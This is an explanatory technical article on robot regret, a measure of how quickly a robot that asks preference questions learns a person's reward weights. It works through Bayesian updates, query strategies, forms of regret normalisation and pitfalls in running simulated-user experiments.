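# Robot regret as a measure of how quickly a robot learns a person's preferences

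## How a robot learns preferences by asking questions

Robot regret is a measure used in human–robot interaction research. It is the average reward a person loses, judged by their own standards, when a robot acts on what it has learned so far about their preferences. Researchers plot it against the number of questions the robot has asked, and a curve that drops early means the robot needed few answers to behave well. The measure is used when a robot learns by showing a person two or more ways of doing a task, asking which they prefer, and revising its estimate of what they care about.

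A person can also teach a robot by demonstrating the task, but an arm with many joints is hard to steer by hand, and people do not always demonstrate what they want. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020) cites evidence that people prefer an autonomous car to drive more timidly than they drive themselves. Asking people to compare two options avoids both problems, but each answer conveys little. *APReL* (Bıyık, Talati and Sadigh, 2021), a paper on a software library for this kind of learning, notes that a choice between two options carries at most one bit of information. People will answer only a limited number of questions, so the robot's choice of questions matters a good deal.

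### Trajectories, features and weights

Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey (2021), in *Here's What I've Learned*, use the example of a robot arm that puts away dishes. The person wants the arm to carry the dishes close to the table, so that they will not break if they fall, and to stack them. The robot starts with no information about either preference.

A trajectory, ξ, is one complete course of behaviour that the arm could carry out, from picking up a dish to letting go of it. The robot can measure certain properties of any trajectory, and these are its features, f(ξ). Two will do here: the average height of the arm above the table, and the distance between the place where the dish ends up and the stack. The reward function is the score that the person gives a trajectory, and the usual model makes it a weighted sum of the features:

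R(ξ, θ) = θ · f(ξ) = θ_height × height + θ_stack × stacking distance

The numbers in θ are the preference weights. A negative weight on height means the person likes a trajectory less the higher it goes. The person's true weights are θ*, and in the dish example both are negative. The robot can compute the highest-scoring trajectory for any θ, so it only has to learn θ*.

Multiplying every weight by the same positive number doesn't change the ranking of trajectories, so Habibian and colleagues fix the length of θ at 1. The linear form is a more serious restriction. A designer picks the features beforehand, and if the person dislikes the clatter of plates but no feature measures noise, no value of θ can express that dislike. *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (2020) calls the linear assumption very limiting and fits a more flexible curve instead. The APReL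 paper keeps the linear assumption because it makes the calculations tractable.

### One question and one update

The robot's belief, b(θ), is a probability distribution over the weights, given the answers so far. In the experiments it covers a continuous range of weights, which the robot approximates with a large random sample. To follow one update by hand, suppose instead only three settings of θ are possible and the robot starts with equal belief in each. Each setting describes a person who wants the dishes stacked, but the three people have different preferences about height.

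The robot now shows two trajectories that both end on the stack. One carries the dish low, at a height of 0, and the other carries it high, at a height of 2.5, in units the designer chose. The person picks the low one.

How much should the robot make of that answer? People hesitate and make mistakes, above all when the options are close, so the standard model treats the choice as noisy. The person picks the low trajectory with probability

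P(low | θ) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[R(low, θ) − R(high, θ)]))

If the two trajectories have equal reward, the probability that the person chooses the low one is 50%. It rises to 88% if the low trajectory's reward is higher by 2, and to above 99% if it is higher by 5. *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Bıyık and Sadigh, 2018) writes the same model in terms of θ · (f(low) − f(high)), so any feature with the same value in both trajectories cancels. Here both trajectories stack the dish, so the person's answer gives information only about height.

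Bayes' rule then multiplies the belief in each θ by the probability that such a person would have given this answer, and rescales the results so that they add up to one:

b_new(θ) ∝ P(answer | θ) × b(θ)

| Weights (height, stacking distance) | Belief before | Chance of answering "low" | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants it low (−0.8, −0.6) | 33% | 88% | 59% |
| Indifferent to height (0, −1) | 33% | 50% | 33% |
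| Wants it high (0.8, −0.6) | 33% | 12% | 8% |

Asking the same question again and getting the same answer would bring the top row to about 75%. That figure depends on the assumption, stated in Bıyık and colleagues' 2020 paper, that each answer is independent of the earlier ones given θ. A person who sees the same pair twice will probably repeat the first answer, so the robot would count one piece of evidence twice.

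### What each query strategy maximises

A query strategy is the rule by which the robot picks its next question. Finding the best sequence of questions is computationally intractable in general, so the strategies below optimize only the next question. Even so, *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (2024) describes active methods as extremely slow in practice, because they often have to sample from a belief over a continuous space, and it proposes generating several questions at a time.

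**Random querying** chooses uniformly at random from all feasible pairs of trajectories, without maximising any objective. Researchers use it as a baseline that a more sophisticated strategy should beat.

**Volume removal** looks for the question whose answer should cut away the most probability from the belief, before the rescaling step. Write P(q) for the chance of answer q, averaged over the belief. The strategy maximises

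1 − Σ P(q)²

where the sum runs over the possible answers. For a pair of trajectories this amounts to seeking a question on which the robot's prediction is as near as possible to fifty-fifty.

*Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) proved that this objective has a flaw. Suppose the robot shows the same trajectory twice and asks which the person prefers. The model gives each option a 50% chance whatever θ is, so the objective reaches ½, its maximum for two options, even though the answer doesn't change the robot's belief. The low-or-high question about the dishes also scores ½, so volume removal ranks that useful question no higher than the useless one.

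Volume removal had still worked well in practice. Bıyık and colleagues attribute this to the search procedure, which tends to get stuck on locally good questions and so misses the global optimum, a worthless question comparing two identical options. They also criticize the method for choosing pairs that barely differ. If a household robot's belief about the right speed is uniform between 0 and 10 metres per second, volume removal leads it to ask whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1. The question splits the range in half, but hardly anyone could answer it. Letting people reply "about equal" stops identical pairs from being the optimum.

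**Information gain** is the expected reduction in the robot's uncertainty about θ from one answer. With H for entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in bits, the robot maximises

H(q) − E[H(q | θ)]

The left-hand term is the robot's uncertainty about the person's answer. The subtracted term is the uncertainty that would remain if the robot knew θ, which is the person's own uncertainty about the answer. In the dish example, the low-or-high question scores 1 − 0.68 = 0.32 bits. A pair of identical trajectories scores 1 − 1 = 0, the lowest possible score, so this method avoids the flaw in volume removal. The subtracted term also makes the robot favour questions that people can answer with some confidence.

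**Maximum-regret querying** comes from Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2020), in *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret*. The robot looks for two settings of the weights, θ₁ and θ₂, that are both plausible and whose best trajectories would be bad substitutes for each other, and it shows the person those two trajectories. It maximises

b(θ₁) × b(θ₂) × [L(θ₁, θ₂) + L(θ₂, θ₁)]

where L(θ₁, θ₂) is the reward lost, by the lights of θ₂, if the robot carries out the best trajectory for θ₁. The 2020 paper mostly worked with ratios of costs; Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback*, restated the loss as a difference in reward, the form used here. With the starting belief in the dish example, the strategy pairs the person who wants the dishes low with the one who wants them high, since each would lose 2 units of reward under the other's favourite. The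 reasoning behind it is that many different weights lead to the same best trajectory, and questions that only separate such weights do nothing for the robot's behaviour.

**Revealing questions** are meant to show the person what the robot has learned. Habibian and colleagues summarise this learning as the average and spread of the features of the trajectories the robot might now choose. They assume that people infer what the robot has learned from its questions. For example, if the options differ in height but not in stacking, people infer that the robot is still unsure about height. The robot uses this model to pick the question that would most strengthen the person's belief in the correct summary.

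A revealing question can be useless to the robot. In one of the paper's examples, both trajectories stack the dishes, but one starts low and ends high while the other does the reverse. The person can see that the robot is unsure about height, but the average height is the same in both trajectories, so the robot learns nothing from the answer about the weight on height. Habibian and colleagues therefore also define a combined strategy that adds the revealing score to the information gain, with a number λ that sets how much the revealing score counts.

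### Why experiments use simulated users

To determine which strategy learns fastest, a researcher has to compare what the robot learned with θ*, but nobody can measure a real person's θ* directly. People find it hard to put weights on their own preferences, which is much of the reason for asking them to compare trajectories instead. Most comparisons of strategies therefore rely on a simulated user, a program with known weights that answers the robot's questions. In *Do we use the Right Measure?*, Wilde and Alonso-Mora (2023) write that simulated input plays such a large part in this field because a ground truth is available.

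The researcher draws a θ* at random, the program answers each question using the noisy choice model, and the researcher scores the robot against θ* after every answer. Habibian and colleagues did this for 100 simulated users with 20 questions each, on a robot arm and on a simulated car. Their users could also answer "I don't know". Under their formula, when two trajectories had equal reward, a user gave that answer about 46% of the time and picked each trajectory about 27% of the time. When the rewards differed by 2, a user answered "I don't know" 22% of the time and picked the better trajectory 73% of the time.

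Simulated users are convenient, but drawing their weights uniformly at random produces some people who are unlikely to exist. Wilde and colleagues mention in their 2020 paper that some of their simulated passengers wanted the car not to follow the road. I think the main worry is that the program simulating the user often answers by the same formula the robot uses to interpret the answers, so the robot's model of the person is correct by construction.

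Wilde and colleagues' robot assumed that every answer had the same 85% chance of being right, but their simulated users made more mistakes when the two trajectories were close.

Robot regret is meant to measure how good the robot's chosen behaviour would be after n questions, so it scores the reward which that behaviour loses under θ*. It doesn't score the estimated weights, because the robot can behave well while it is still unsure of them. For example, if the person is the one in the top row of the table, the robot gives that row a probability of only 59% after one answer. But averaging the weights over the robot's belief gives roughly −0.41 for height and −0.73 for stacking distance, and the best trajectory for those weights carries the dishes low and stacks them, which is what the person wants. More questions would sharpen the estimate of θ without changing anything the arm does. A score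 for the weights alone would still show room for improvement, even though the person watching the robot would have no complaint.

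## Defining robot regret

Habibian and colleagues write robot regret as an average over the robot's belief:

robot regret = E_θ∼b [ R(ξ_θ\*, θ\*) − R(ξ_θ, θ\*) ]

Here ξ_θ is the trajectory with the highest reward for a person whose weights are θ, so ξ_θ\* is the real person's favourite trajectory. R(ξ_θ\*, θ\*) is the reward the person gets from that trajectory, and R(ξ_θ, θ\*) is the reward they get if the robot acts as though their weights were θ. The difference can't be negative, because no trajectory has a higher reward under θ\* than ξ_θ\*. It is zero whenever θ leads to the person's favourite trajectory. The expectation E_θ∼b averages the difference over θ, counting each θ in proportion to its probability under the current belief.

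Both rewards use θ\*, so a robot can't compute its own robot regret. It would need the very weights it is trying to learn.

The name comes from a figure in which Habibian and colleagues plot "robot regret" beside "human error". Human error is the gap between what the robot has learned and what the person thinks it has learned. Despite the name "robot regret", the person loses the reward. Mirenzi and Admoni (2026), in *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning*, use the same name and formula in a study where 101 people taught a simulated robot to arrange a fork, a knife and a cup around a plate.

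### An example with three trajectories

Suppose a robot can carry a tray across a room in three ways. Each trajectory has two features, speed and smoothness, scored from 0 to 1. Trajectory A is fast and jerky, with features (1, 0). Trajectory C is slow and smooth, with features (0, 1). Trajectory B is a compromise, with features (0.7, 0.7).

The robot considers three settings of the weights: (1, 0) for a person who cares only about speed, (0.6, 0.8) for one who cares about both speed and smoothness, and (0, 1) for one who cares only about smoothness. The real person's weights are (0.6, 0.8). To that person, A is worth 0.6, B is worth 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.98, and C is worth 0.8.

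| Possible weights θ | Belief | Best trajectory for θ | Its reward under θ\* | Reward lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.25 | A | 0.60 | 0.38 |
| (0.6, 0.8), the true weights | 0.50 | B | 0.98 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 0.25 | C | 0.80 | 0.18 |

Robot regret is 0.25 × 0.38 + 0.5 × 0 + 0.25 × 0.18 = 0.14. The robot gives the two wrong settings the same probability, but mistaking this person for someone who cares only about speed adds about twice as much regret as mistaking them for someone who cares only about smoothness.

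### The trajectory the robot would deploy

When the questions stop, the robot has to carry out one trajectory. The figure of 0.14 is what the person would lose on average if the robot drew a θ at random from its belief and carried out the best trajectory for that θ. Robots in this literature usually do something else. The 2020 algorithm of Wilde and colleagues, for example, averages the weights over the belief and returns the path that is optimal for the average. With θ̄ for the mean weights, the regret of the deployed trajectory is then

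R(ξ_θ\*, θ\*) − R(ξ_θ̄, θ\*)

There is a good reason to act on the mean. Because reward is linear in the weights, the expected reward of any trajectory is

E_θ∼b [θ · f(ξ)] = E_θ∼b [θ] · f(ξ) = θ̄ · f(ξ)

so the trajectory that is best for the mean weights is also the one with the highest expected reward under the belief. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses the same linearity in a proof that acting optimally for the mean reward function minimises expected regret. If the reward depended on θ in a curved way, the step from the left of that line to the middle would fail.

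In the example, the mean weights are (0.55, 0.65), which give rewards of 0.55 for A, 0.84 for B and 0.65 for C. The robot therefore deploys B. This is the person's favourite, so the regret of the deployed trajectory is 0, while robot regret is 0.14.

The two measures can differ by much more. Suppose the robot splits its belief evenly between (1, 0) and (0, 1) and has wrongly ruled out the true weights. The mean is (0.5, 0.5), so B still scores highest, by 0.7 to 0.5, and the person still gets their favourite. Judged only by the deployed trajectory, the robot would get a perfect score, but its robot regret is 0.28, double the earlier value.

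Mirenzi and Admoni give a related reason for averaging over the belief when measuring alignment, the cosine of the angle between the estimated and true weights. A single answer can point the mean weights in exactly the right direction, so the mean would score perfectly even if the robot had narrowed its belief very little.

However, robot regret scores trajectories that the robot would never carry out. To judge whether the person will be satisfied with the robot tomorrow, in this room and with this tray, a researcher would score the deployed trajectory. Robot regret is more useful for measuring how far the robot still is from settling on the right behaviour.

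For a particular person, the regret of the deployed trajectory can exceed robot regret. It cannot do so on average over people drawn from the belief, because the trajectory for the mean weights has the highest expected reward. For example, if the belief puts probability 0.75 on (1, 0) and 0.25 on the person's true weights, the mean is (0.9, 0.2) and the robot deploys A. The person's regret is then 0.38, but robot regret is only 0.285, because a random draw from the belief would pick B a quarter of the time.

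Some robots act on the most probable weights instead of the mean weights, and *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes both choices for robots that learn from demonstrations. The choice can change how much the person loses. For example, suppose the robot assigns probabilities of 0.3, 0.1 and 0.6 to the weights in the table, in order. If it acts on the most probable weights, (0, 1), it deploys C and the person loses 0.18, but if it acts on the mean weights, (0.36, 0.68), it deploys B and the person loses nothing.

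*Sequential Anomaly Detection using Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) repeats a warning from earlier work that, when a robot learns from demonstrations, the mean reward function can lead to behaviour inconsistent with what the demonstrator did, because it averages over many reward functions that are themselves inconsistent with the demonstrations. Error-free comparisons avoid this problem. Each answer implies that θ · (f(chosen) − f(rejected)) is at least zero, and if every θ left in the belief satisfies that condition, so does their average. With noisy answers, the belief keeps some probability on weights that contradict what the person said, so the mean may contradict it too.

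### How one answer changes regret

If the robot holds the earlier belief of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25 and people answer without error, the questions "A or C" and "B or C" are equally informative. Only a person with weights (1, 0) would answer A to the first question, and only a person with weights (0, 1) would answer B to the second. For either question, the robot therefore expects the answer C with probability 0.75 and the other answer with probability 0.25. An error-free person has no uncertainty about their own answer, so each question has an information gain of 0.81 bits.

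When asked "A or C", the real person chooses C. This answer eliminates the weights (1, 0), so the belief becomes two thirds on the true weights and one third on (0, 1). Robot regret falls from 0.14 to 0.18 / 3 = 0.06.

The same person answers "B or C" with B. That answer eliminates (0, 1) but leaves one third of the belief on (1, 0), the mistake with the larger loss, so robot regret falls only to 0.38 / 3 ≈ 0.127. After either question, the true weights have a probability of two thirds and the robot has gained the same amount of information. Maximising information gain therefore gives no reason to prefer "A or C", whereas the objective of maximum-regret querying includes the losses.

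A correct answer can also increase robot regret. With the belief of 0.3, 0.1 and 0.6, robot regret is 0.3 × 0.38 + 0.6 × 0.18 = 0.222. The robot asks "B or C" and the person truthfully says B. The robot drops (0, 1) and rescales the remaining probabilities, so the probability of the true weights rises from 0.1 to 0.25, but the probability of (1, 0) rises from 0.3 to 0.75. Robot regret rises to 0.75 × 0.38 = 0.285. The deployed trajectory also gets worse, changing from B to A.

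Mirenzi and Admoni worked out when this happens to alignment averaged over the belief. They found that the change depends on how much belief the answer removes and on whether the removed part was better or worse aligned than the belief as a whole. Robot regret is also an average over the belief, so the same algebra applies to it. If an error-free answer removes a share V of the belief,

change in robot regret = V / (1 − V) × (robot regret before − average loss of the removed weights)

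Here V is 0.6, and the change is 1.5 × (0.222 − 0.18) = 0.063. Regret rises whenever the weights that the robot discards have lower regret, on average, than its whole belief did. In Mirenzi and Admoni's analysis, alignment can't fall on the first answer if the robot starts with a uniform belief over all directions. But in the tray example, if the three settings start out equally likely, the answer "B" to "B or C" raises robot regret slightly, from 0.187 to 0.19.

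"B or C" is still a good question on average. If the real person could be any of the three, with probabilities 0.3, 0.1 and 0.6, the answer reduces average robot regret from 0.41 to 0.05. The question does badly for one type of person, to whom the robot had given a probability of 10%. Habibian and colleagues write that regret will decrease as the robot collects answers, which is a fair description of an average over many simulated users. For a single user, regret can rise after some answers, even if the user makes no mistakes and the robot's calculations are right.

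### Differences, ratios and shares

Robot regret as defined above is an absolute regret, the difference between two rewards. It works for rewards of any sign, but its size depends on the units. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) points out that multiplying every reward by ten raises a regret of 1 to 10 without changing which behaviour is best. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) similarly derives a limit on regret that grows in proportion to the size of the reward function.

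Fixing the length of θ at 1 sets the scale of the weights but not the units of the features, so how strict a fixed cut-off is depends on those units. In one of their user studies, Habibian and colleagues counted the robot as ready for deployment once regret fell below 0.2. In the tray example, the worst trajectory gives the person only 0.38 less reward than the best one, and robot regret starts at 0.14, so the robot would meet that standard before asking any questions.

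Relative regret avoids the problem of units by dividing. Wilde and Alonso-Mora define it for a single estimate of the weights, whose best trajectory is ξ, as

relative regret = 1 − R(ξ, θ\*) / R(ξ_θ\*, θ\*)

If the robot deploys C, relative regret is 1 − 0.8 / 0.98, or about 18%. For tasks described by costs, Wilde and colleagues (2020) divide the chosen path's cost by the lowest possible cost. A perfect path scores 1, and they subtract 1 when they want an error that starts from zero. The ratio is easy to interpret when the cost is something like travel time, since 1.2 then means the trip took 20% longer than necessary.

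Ratios break down in ways that differences do not:

- **Negative rewards.** In a path-planning example from Wilde and Alonso-Mora, the best path has a reward of −5.84 and one estimate leads to a path worth −6.36. The ratio is 1.09, and the formula gives a relative regret of −9%, as if the robot had outdone the best possible path. Wilde and Alonso-Mora therefore turn the ratio upside down when rewards are negative, which gives 8%.
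- **A best reward of zero.** A person who wants dishes carried low and stacked gives the ideal trajectory a reward of exactly 0, because its height and stacking distance are both 0. The original ratio divides by zero. The inverted ratio is 0 for every other trajectory, so relative regret is 100% whether the arm carries the dish a millimetre too high or two metres too high.
- **Mixed signs.** A person who wants the dishes carried high, with weights (0.8, −0.6), gives a reward of 2 to a stacked dish carried at a height of 2.5. A dish carried at height 0 and put down one unit from the stack is worth −0.6. Relative regret is 130%, which makes no sense as a share of anything. Wilde and Alonso-Mora say that rewards need normalising in such cases.

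Relative regret also depends on where the designer puts the zero of a feature. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* notes that adding a constant to the reward function changes the denominator of relative regret, and measuring height from the floor instead of the table adds such a constant. Suppose the table stands 5 units above the floor. For the person who wants dishes low, with a weight of −0.8 on height, the low trajectory then has a reward of −4 and the high one −6. The inverted ratio gives a relative regret of 33%, compared with 100% when height is measured from the table, although the absolute regret is 2 in both cases.

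Dividing regret by the range between the best and worst possible reward removes both the units and the zero point. *STARC* (2023) uses this approach to compare pairs of reward functions. For each function, the method finds the best behaviour, then finds the worst by maximising the negative of the reward. It then calculates regret when behaviour is chosen using one function and scored with the other, does the same with the functions swapped, divides each regret by the range of possible returns, and averages the two results. If the range is zero, every behaviour is equally good and regret is also zero, so the method divides by 1 instead.

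In the tray example, the range is 0.98 − 0.6 = 0.38, and a robot regret of 0.14 is 37% of it. This form also has a weakness, because the worst trajectory affects the score even if no robot would pick it. Adding a fourth trajectory in which the robot stands still, with features (0, 0), increases the range to 0.98, and the same regret becomes 14%.

| Form | Calculation | Perfect score | Where it fails |
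|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute regret | best reward − reward obtained | 0 | Depends on the units of the reward |
| Relative regret | 1 − reward obtained / best reward | 0 | Best reward of zero, mixed signs, shifted zero point; negative rewards need the ratio inverted |
| Cost ratio | cost incurred / lowest cost | 1 | Lowest cost of zero, mixed signs, shifted zero point |
| Share of the range | (best reward − reward obtained) / (best − worst reward) | 0 | Depends on the worst trajectory in the set |

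Absolute regret is the safest form for comparing query strategies on one task, since every strategy is scored in the same units. Scores need to be normalised before they can be compared across tasks, and a paper that does this should state which trajectories it counted as the best and the worst.

### Regret after n questions and regret summed over questions

The value at one point on a robot regret curve is the loss if learning stopped after n questions. Elsewhere in machine learning, "regret" more often means a running total. *Reasoning without Regret* (2025) gives a standard version of it:

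R_T = Σ ( J(π\*) − J(π_k) ), summed over the steps k = 0 to T − 1

J(π_k) is the expected return of the policy, or rule for acting, that the learner is using at step k, and J(π\*) is the expected return of the best fixed policy. This total suits a learner that does its task while it learns, because each of its poor actions has consequences. A robot that asks questions mostly avoids those consequences. It shows the person possible trajectories on a screen, where a poor option takes some of their time and patience but doesn't spill a tray.

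The two quantities can rank the same questions differently. If the robot again starts from the belief of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25 and asks "A or C" and then "B or C", robot regret goes from 0.14 to 0.06 to 0. In the opposite order, it goes from 0.14 to 0.127 to 0. Both orders end at the same regret, but the sum over the three points is 0.20 for the first order and 0.267 for the second. The total is lower when the robot learns the more useful information early.

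Mirenzi and Admoni report a third quantity, the regret drop, which adds up decreases in regret instead of levels. In their study, a participant and a simulated co-teacher alternated every two rounds for 16 rounds. They summed only the changes in the participant's own eight rounds, to exclude the co-teacher's contribution. Summing the decreases over all 16 rounds would have given the regret at the start minus the regret at the end.

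### Regret as a model of choice and as a decision rule

In some work on learning from preferences, regret describes how people choose between options rather than how well the robot has learned. The usual choice model assumes that people compare the rewards of the two options they see. This is less plausible when the options are short trajectory segments, because the robot can collect little reward in a segment and still end it in an excellent position. A segment's regret accounts for that end position. It is the best total reward achievable from the segment's start, minus the sum of the reward collected in the segment and the best total reward still achievable from its end.

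Suppose two segments start from the same place. In the first, the robot has a score of −1 so far but can't avoid losing another 4. In the second, it has −2 but doesn't have to lose any more. A person who compares the scores so far will prefer the first segment, while someone who compares regret will prefer the second, because it can finish at −2 instead of −5.

Knox and colleagues found in 2022 that differences in regret predicted people's choices between segments better than differences in summed reward, according to *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025). *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) describes an experiment that trained people to choose by regret. The experimenters introduced participants to the components of regret one at a time, had them calculate those components for sample segments, and told them not to pick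 a path merely because its score so far was higher. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) applies the idea to training language models, using negative regret as the score that people's preferences reflect.

The choice between these models makes no difference for whole trajectories that start from the same point. No more reward can be gained after a trajectory ends, and both options have the same best alternative, so the difference in regret equals the difference in reward. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* uses whole trajectories and generates its simulated answers from summed reward. However, this makes it harder for the learner to work out which part of a long trajectory led to the preference.

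Minimax regret is a rule for deciding what to do when the true reward or environment is unknown. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, defines the maximum regret of a policy as its regret in the worst case over a class of possible models, and the minimax policy as the one that minimizes this maximum. The rule requires a list of possibilities, but not their probabilities or knowledge of θ\*. In the tray example, regret could be as high as one unit of reward for A or C but is at most 0.3 for B, so the minimax choice is B whatever the robot believes about θ\*.

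A minimax robot and a robot that acts on its mean weights can choose different options as soon as the person answers a question. If the person picks C over A, only the weights (0.6, 0.8) and (0, 1) remain possible. The largest possible regret is now 0.3 for B and 0.18 for C, so the minimax robot switches to C, and the person loses 0.18. Under the mean weights of (0.4, 0.87), B still scores higher than C, 0.887 to 0.867, so the other robot stays with B and the person loses nothing.

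The minimax rule also helps little when there are many possible reward functions. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* notes that Regan and Boutilier used this rule to choose policies over a set of feasible reward functions, and shows that the approach becomes infeasible for a large enough set unless the agent can learn more about the true objective. If the agent can't learn, every policy loses at least half of its value in the worst case.

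## Computing regret and reading learning speed from it

To compute robot regret for one query strategy, a researcher runs a simulation with these steps:

1. Draw true weights θ\* for a simulated user.
2. Use the strategy to pick a question, and let the simulated user answer it.
3. Update the belief b and draw a sample of weights from it.
4. Find the best trajectory for each θ in the sample, and the best trajectory for θ\*.
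5. Score all these trajectories with θ\*, and average the reward lost over the sample.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 for every further question, repeat the run for many users, and plot the average over users against the number of questions.

With N users and M sampled weights for each, the height of the curve after n questions is

regret(n) ≈ (1/N) Σᵢ (1/M) Σⱼ [ R(best trajectory for θ\*ᵢ, θ\*ᵢ) − R(best trajectory for θᵢⱼ, θ\*ᵢ) ]

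where θ\*ᵢ stands for user i's true weights and θᵢⱼ for the jth sample from the robot's belief about that user.

The APReL library by Bıyık and colleagues has separate modules for the user model, the belief, the search for questions and the assessment of what the robot learned. A researcher can therefore change only the query strategy and keep everything else the same. This matters because a fault elsewhere in the loop can look like a difference in learning speed.

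### Drawing the users

Weights drawn uniformly are as likely to be positive as negative, so implausible users can outnumber plausible ones. If three features each have an obviously sensible sign, as when nobody wants the car to hit things, only one simulated user in eight will have the sensible sign on all three. The resulting curve will look normal, so the only way to notice the problem is to plot the users with sensible weights separately.

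One alternative is to choose the weights by hand. In one 2020 experiment, Bıyık and colleagues tuned a single set of weights for each task until it produced reasonable behaviour, then ran the experiment eight times. Those repeats show how much the result depends on chance in the answers, but not how much it varies between people. In other experiments in the same paper, they drew new random weights for each of 100 runs.

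A researcher could also draw weights at random and keep only the sensible ones. The robot's starting belief should then have the same restriction. Otherwise the early part of the curve mostly measures how quickly the robot learns that people dislike collisions, which the designer could have specified in advance.

The units of the features also affect the preferences of the simulated users. In the tray example, A is fast and jerky, C is slow and smooth, and B is a compromise. If both features run from 0 to 1, C is the best trajectory for 26% of the directions in which θ can point without a negative weight. If smoothness runs from 0 to 100 instead, C is best for 98.5% of them. The researcher meant to sample users with varied preferences, but nearly all of them now prefer C, and almost any robot will satisfy them.

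Multiplying every feature by ten makes all regrets ten times larger, and the simulated users also make fewer mistakes. Under the usual choice model, a person picks the better trajectory 55% of the time when the rewards differ by 0.2, and 88% when they differ by 2. The robot therefore learns faster in the rescaled task, and normalising regret afterwards doesn't undo this. It is safer to scale the features before drawing any weights, so that each varies by a similar amount over a large set of trajectories, and to report how often the simulated users answered correctly.

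### Asking the questions

Some simulated users never make mistakes, and a regret curve from one of them will usually drop faster than a curve from people. Fitzgerald, Koppol and colleagues (2023), in *INQUIRE*, tested a robot that can ask for demonstrations, comparisons, corrections or a yes-or-no verdict on one trajectory. Their simulated teacher always picked the best option available to it, which they list as a limitation because real feedback is likely to be somewhat worse.

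The strategies also need comparable sets of questions to choose from. In Wilde and colleagues' driving tasks, the robot that maximised information gain searched 500,000 pairs of random paths. The maximum-regret robot searched 40,000 pairs, built from the best paths for 200 settings of the weights. Giving the information-gain robot optimal paths as well made no difference in these tasks.

The set of paths used for questions made a large difference in Wilde and colleagues' third task, where a mobile robot crosses a building with 18 areas that the user may want it to use or avoid. The information-gain robot did very poorly with random paths, so they gave both robots the same pre-computed paths. Otherwise, much of the gap between the two curves would have come from the supply of questions, and a reader could easily have attributed it to the query strategy.

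### Sampling the belief

To sample from a continuous belief, Bıyık and colleagues used the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a random walk through the possible weights θ. Each step proposes a change to θ. If the new θ is more probable given the answers so far, the walk moves there. Otherwise, it moves there with a probability equal to the new θ's probability divided by the old one's. Over a long run, the walk visits each region in proportion to its probability under the belief.

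A short walk may stay near its starting point and miss other weights that fit the answers just as well. The regret computed from it could be too high or too low, depending on where it got stuck. A researcher can check for this by running two walks from different starting points on the same answers and comparing the regret from each.

Even a perfect sampler leaves some random error. In the tray example with beliefs of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, the losses average 0.14 with a standard deviation of 0.16, so estimating this user's regret from 100 sampled weights would give a standard error of about 0.016. Averaging over many users mostly cancels these errors, but if the walk always gets stuck in the same way, the curve will be biased however many users there are.

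A simpler method is to draw a set of weights once and only change their probabilities after each answer. Wilde and colleagues chose their maximum-regret questions from such a set. After several answers, most of the weights have probabilities near zero, and the results depend on the few that remain. If none of those leads to the person's favourite trajectory, regret will level off above zero even if the robot keeps asking questions.

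After every answer, Fitzgerald and colleagues' robot starts again from random weights and moves each one towards the values that best explain all the feedback. These weights tend to cluster around the best explanation, so they can understate the robot's uncertainty. This would matter more for robot regret, which averages over the whole belief, than for Fitzgerald and colleagues' results, which are based on the single trajectory that was best for the estimated weights.

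### Finding the best trajectories

The definition of regret assumes that the robot can find the best trajectory for any θ. In practice a planner searches for it and may return something worse. If ξ̂_θ is the trajectory that the planner returns, then the loss the researcher measures has two parts:

[R(ξ_θ\*, θ\*) − R(ξ_θ, θ\*)] + [R(ξ_θ, θ\*) − R(ξ̂_θ, θ\*)]

The left bracket is the loss from having the wrong weights, and the right bracket is the loss from poor planning. Suppose the robot in the tray example knows that the person's weights are (0.6, 0.8), but its planner returns C instead of B. The measured loss is 0.18, and no further question can reduce it. On a plot, the curve flattens out above zero, which a reader could mistake for a robot that has stopped learning.

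Wilde and colleagues had this problem in their driving tasks, where L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimiser, sometimes returned suboptimal paths. To reduce the error, they compared each path it returned with a precomputed table of paths, and used the best path in the table if it scored better for the weights in question. The result isn't guaranteed to be the best possible path, but it is at least as good as every path in the table. The mobile robot didn't need the table for this purpose, because it moved on a grid-like set of states for which its planner could always find the best path.

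The planner can also fail on θ\* itself, which makes regret look too small. If it wrongly returns C as the person's favourite, the benchmark is 0.8 instead of 0.98. If the planner then finds B for a sampled θ, the loss is −0.18. True regret can't be negative, so a negative value always means the benchmark is wrong. Researchers should look for negative values in individual runs, since the average over users will usually hide them.

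Planning takes a lot of computing time. With 100 users, 20 questions and 100 sampled weights, one curve needs about 210,000 calls to the planner, counting the point before the first question. Many researchers avoid this by generating a fixed set of trajectories and picking the best one, as APReL does. Regret then measures the loss compared with the best trajectory in the set. If B were missing from the set in the tray example, a robot that chose C would have zero regret, even though the person prefers B.

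### Recognising an easy task

Low regret may only mean that the task is easy. Suppose the robot in the tray example starts out treating every direction of θ with no negative weights as equally likely, and the person's weights are (0.6, 0.8). Robot regret before any question is 0.144, or 38% of the range between the best and worst trajectories. If the compromise, B, scored 0.95 on both speed and smoothness instead of 0.7, it would be the best trajectory for 93% of the directions. Robot regret would then start at 0.042, or 6% of the new range, even though the robot had learned nothing about the person.

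The regret at zero questions is therefore worth reporting for every task. If that regret is already close to zero, the task leaves little room for one strategy to beat another.

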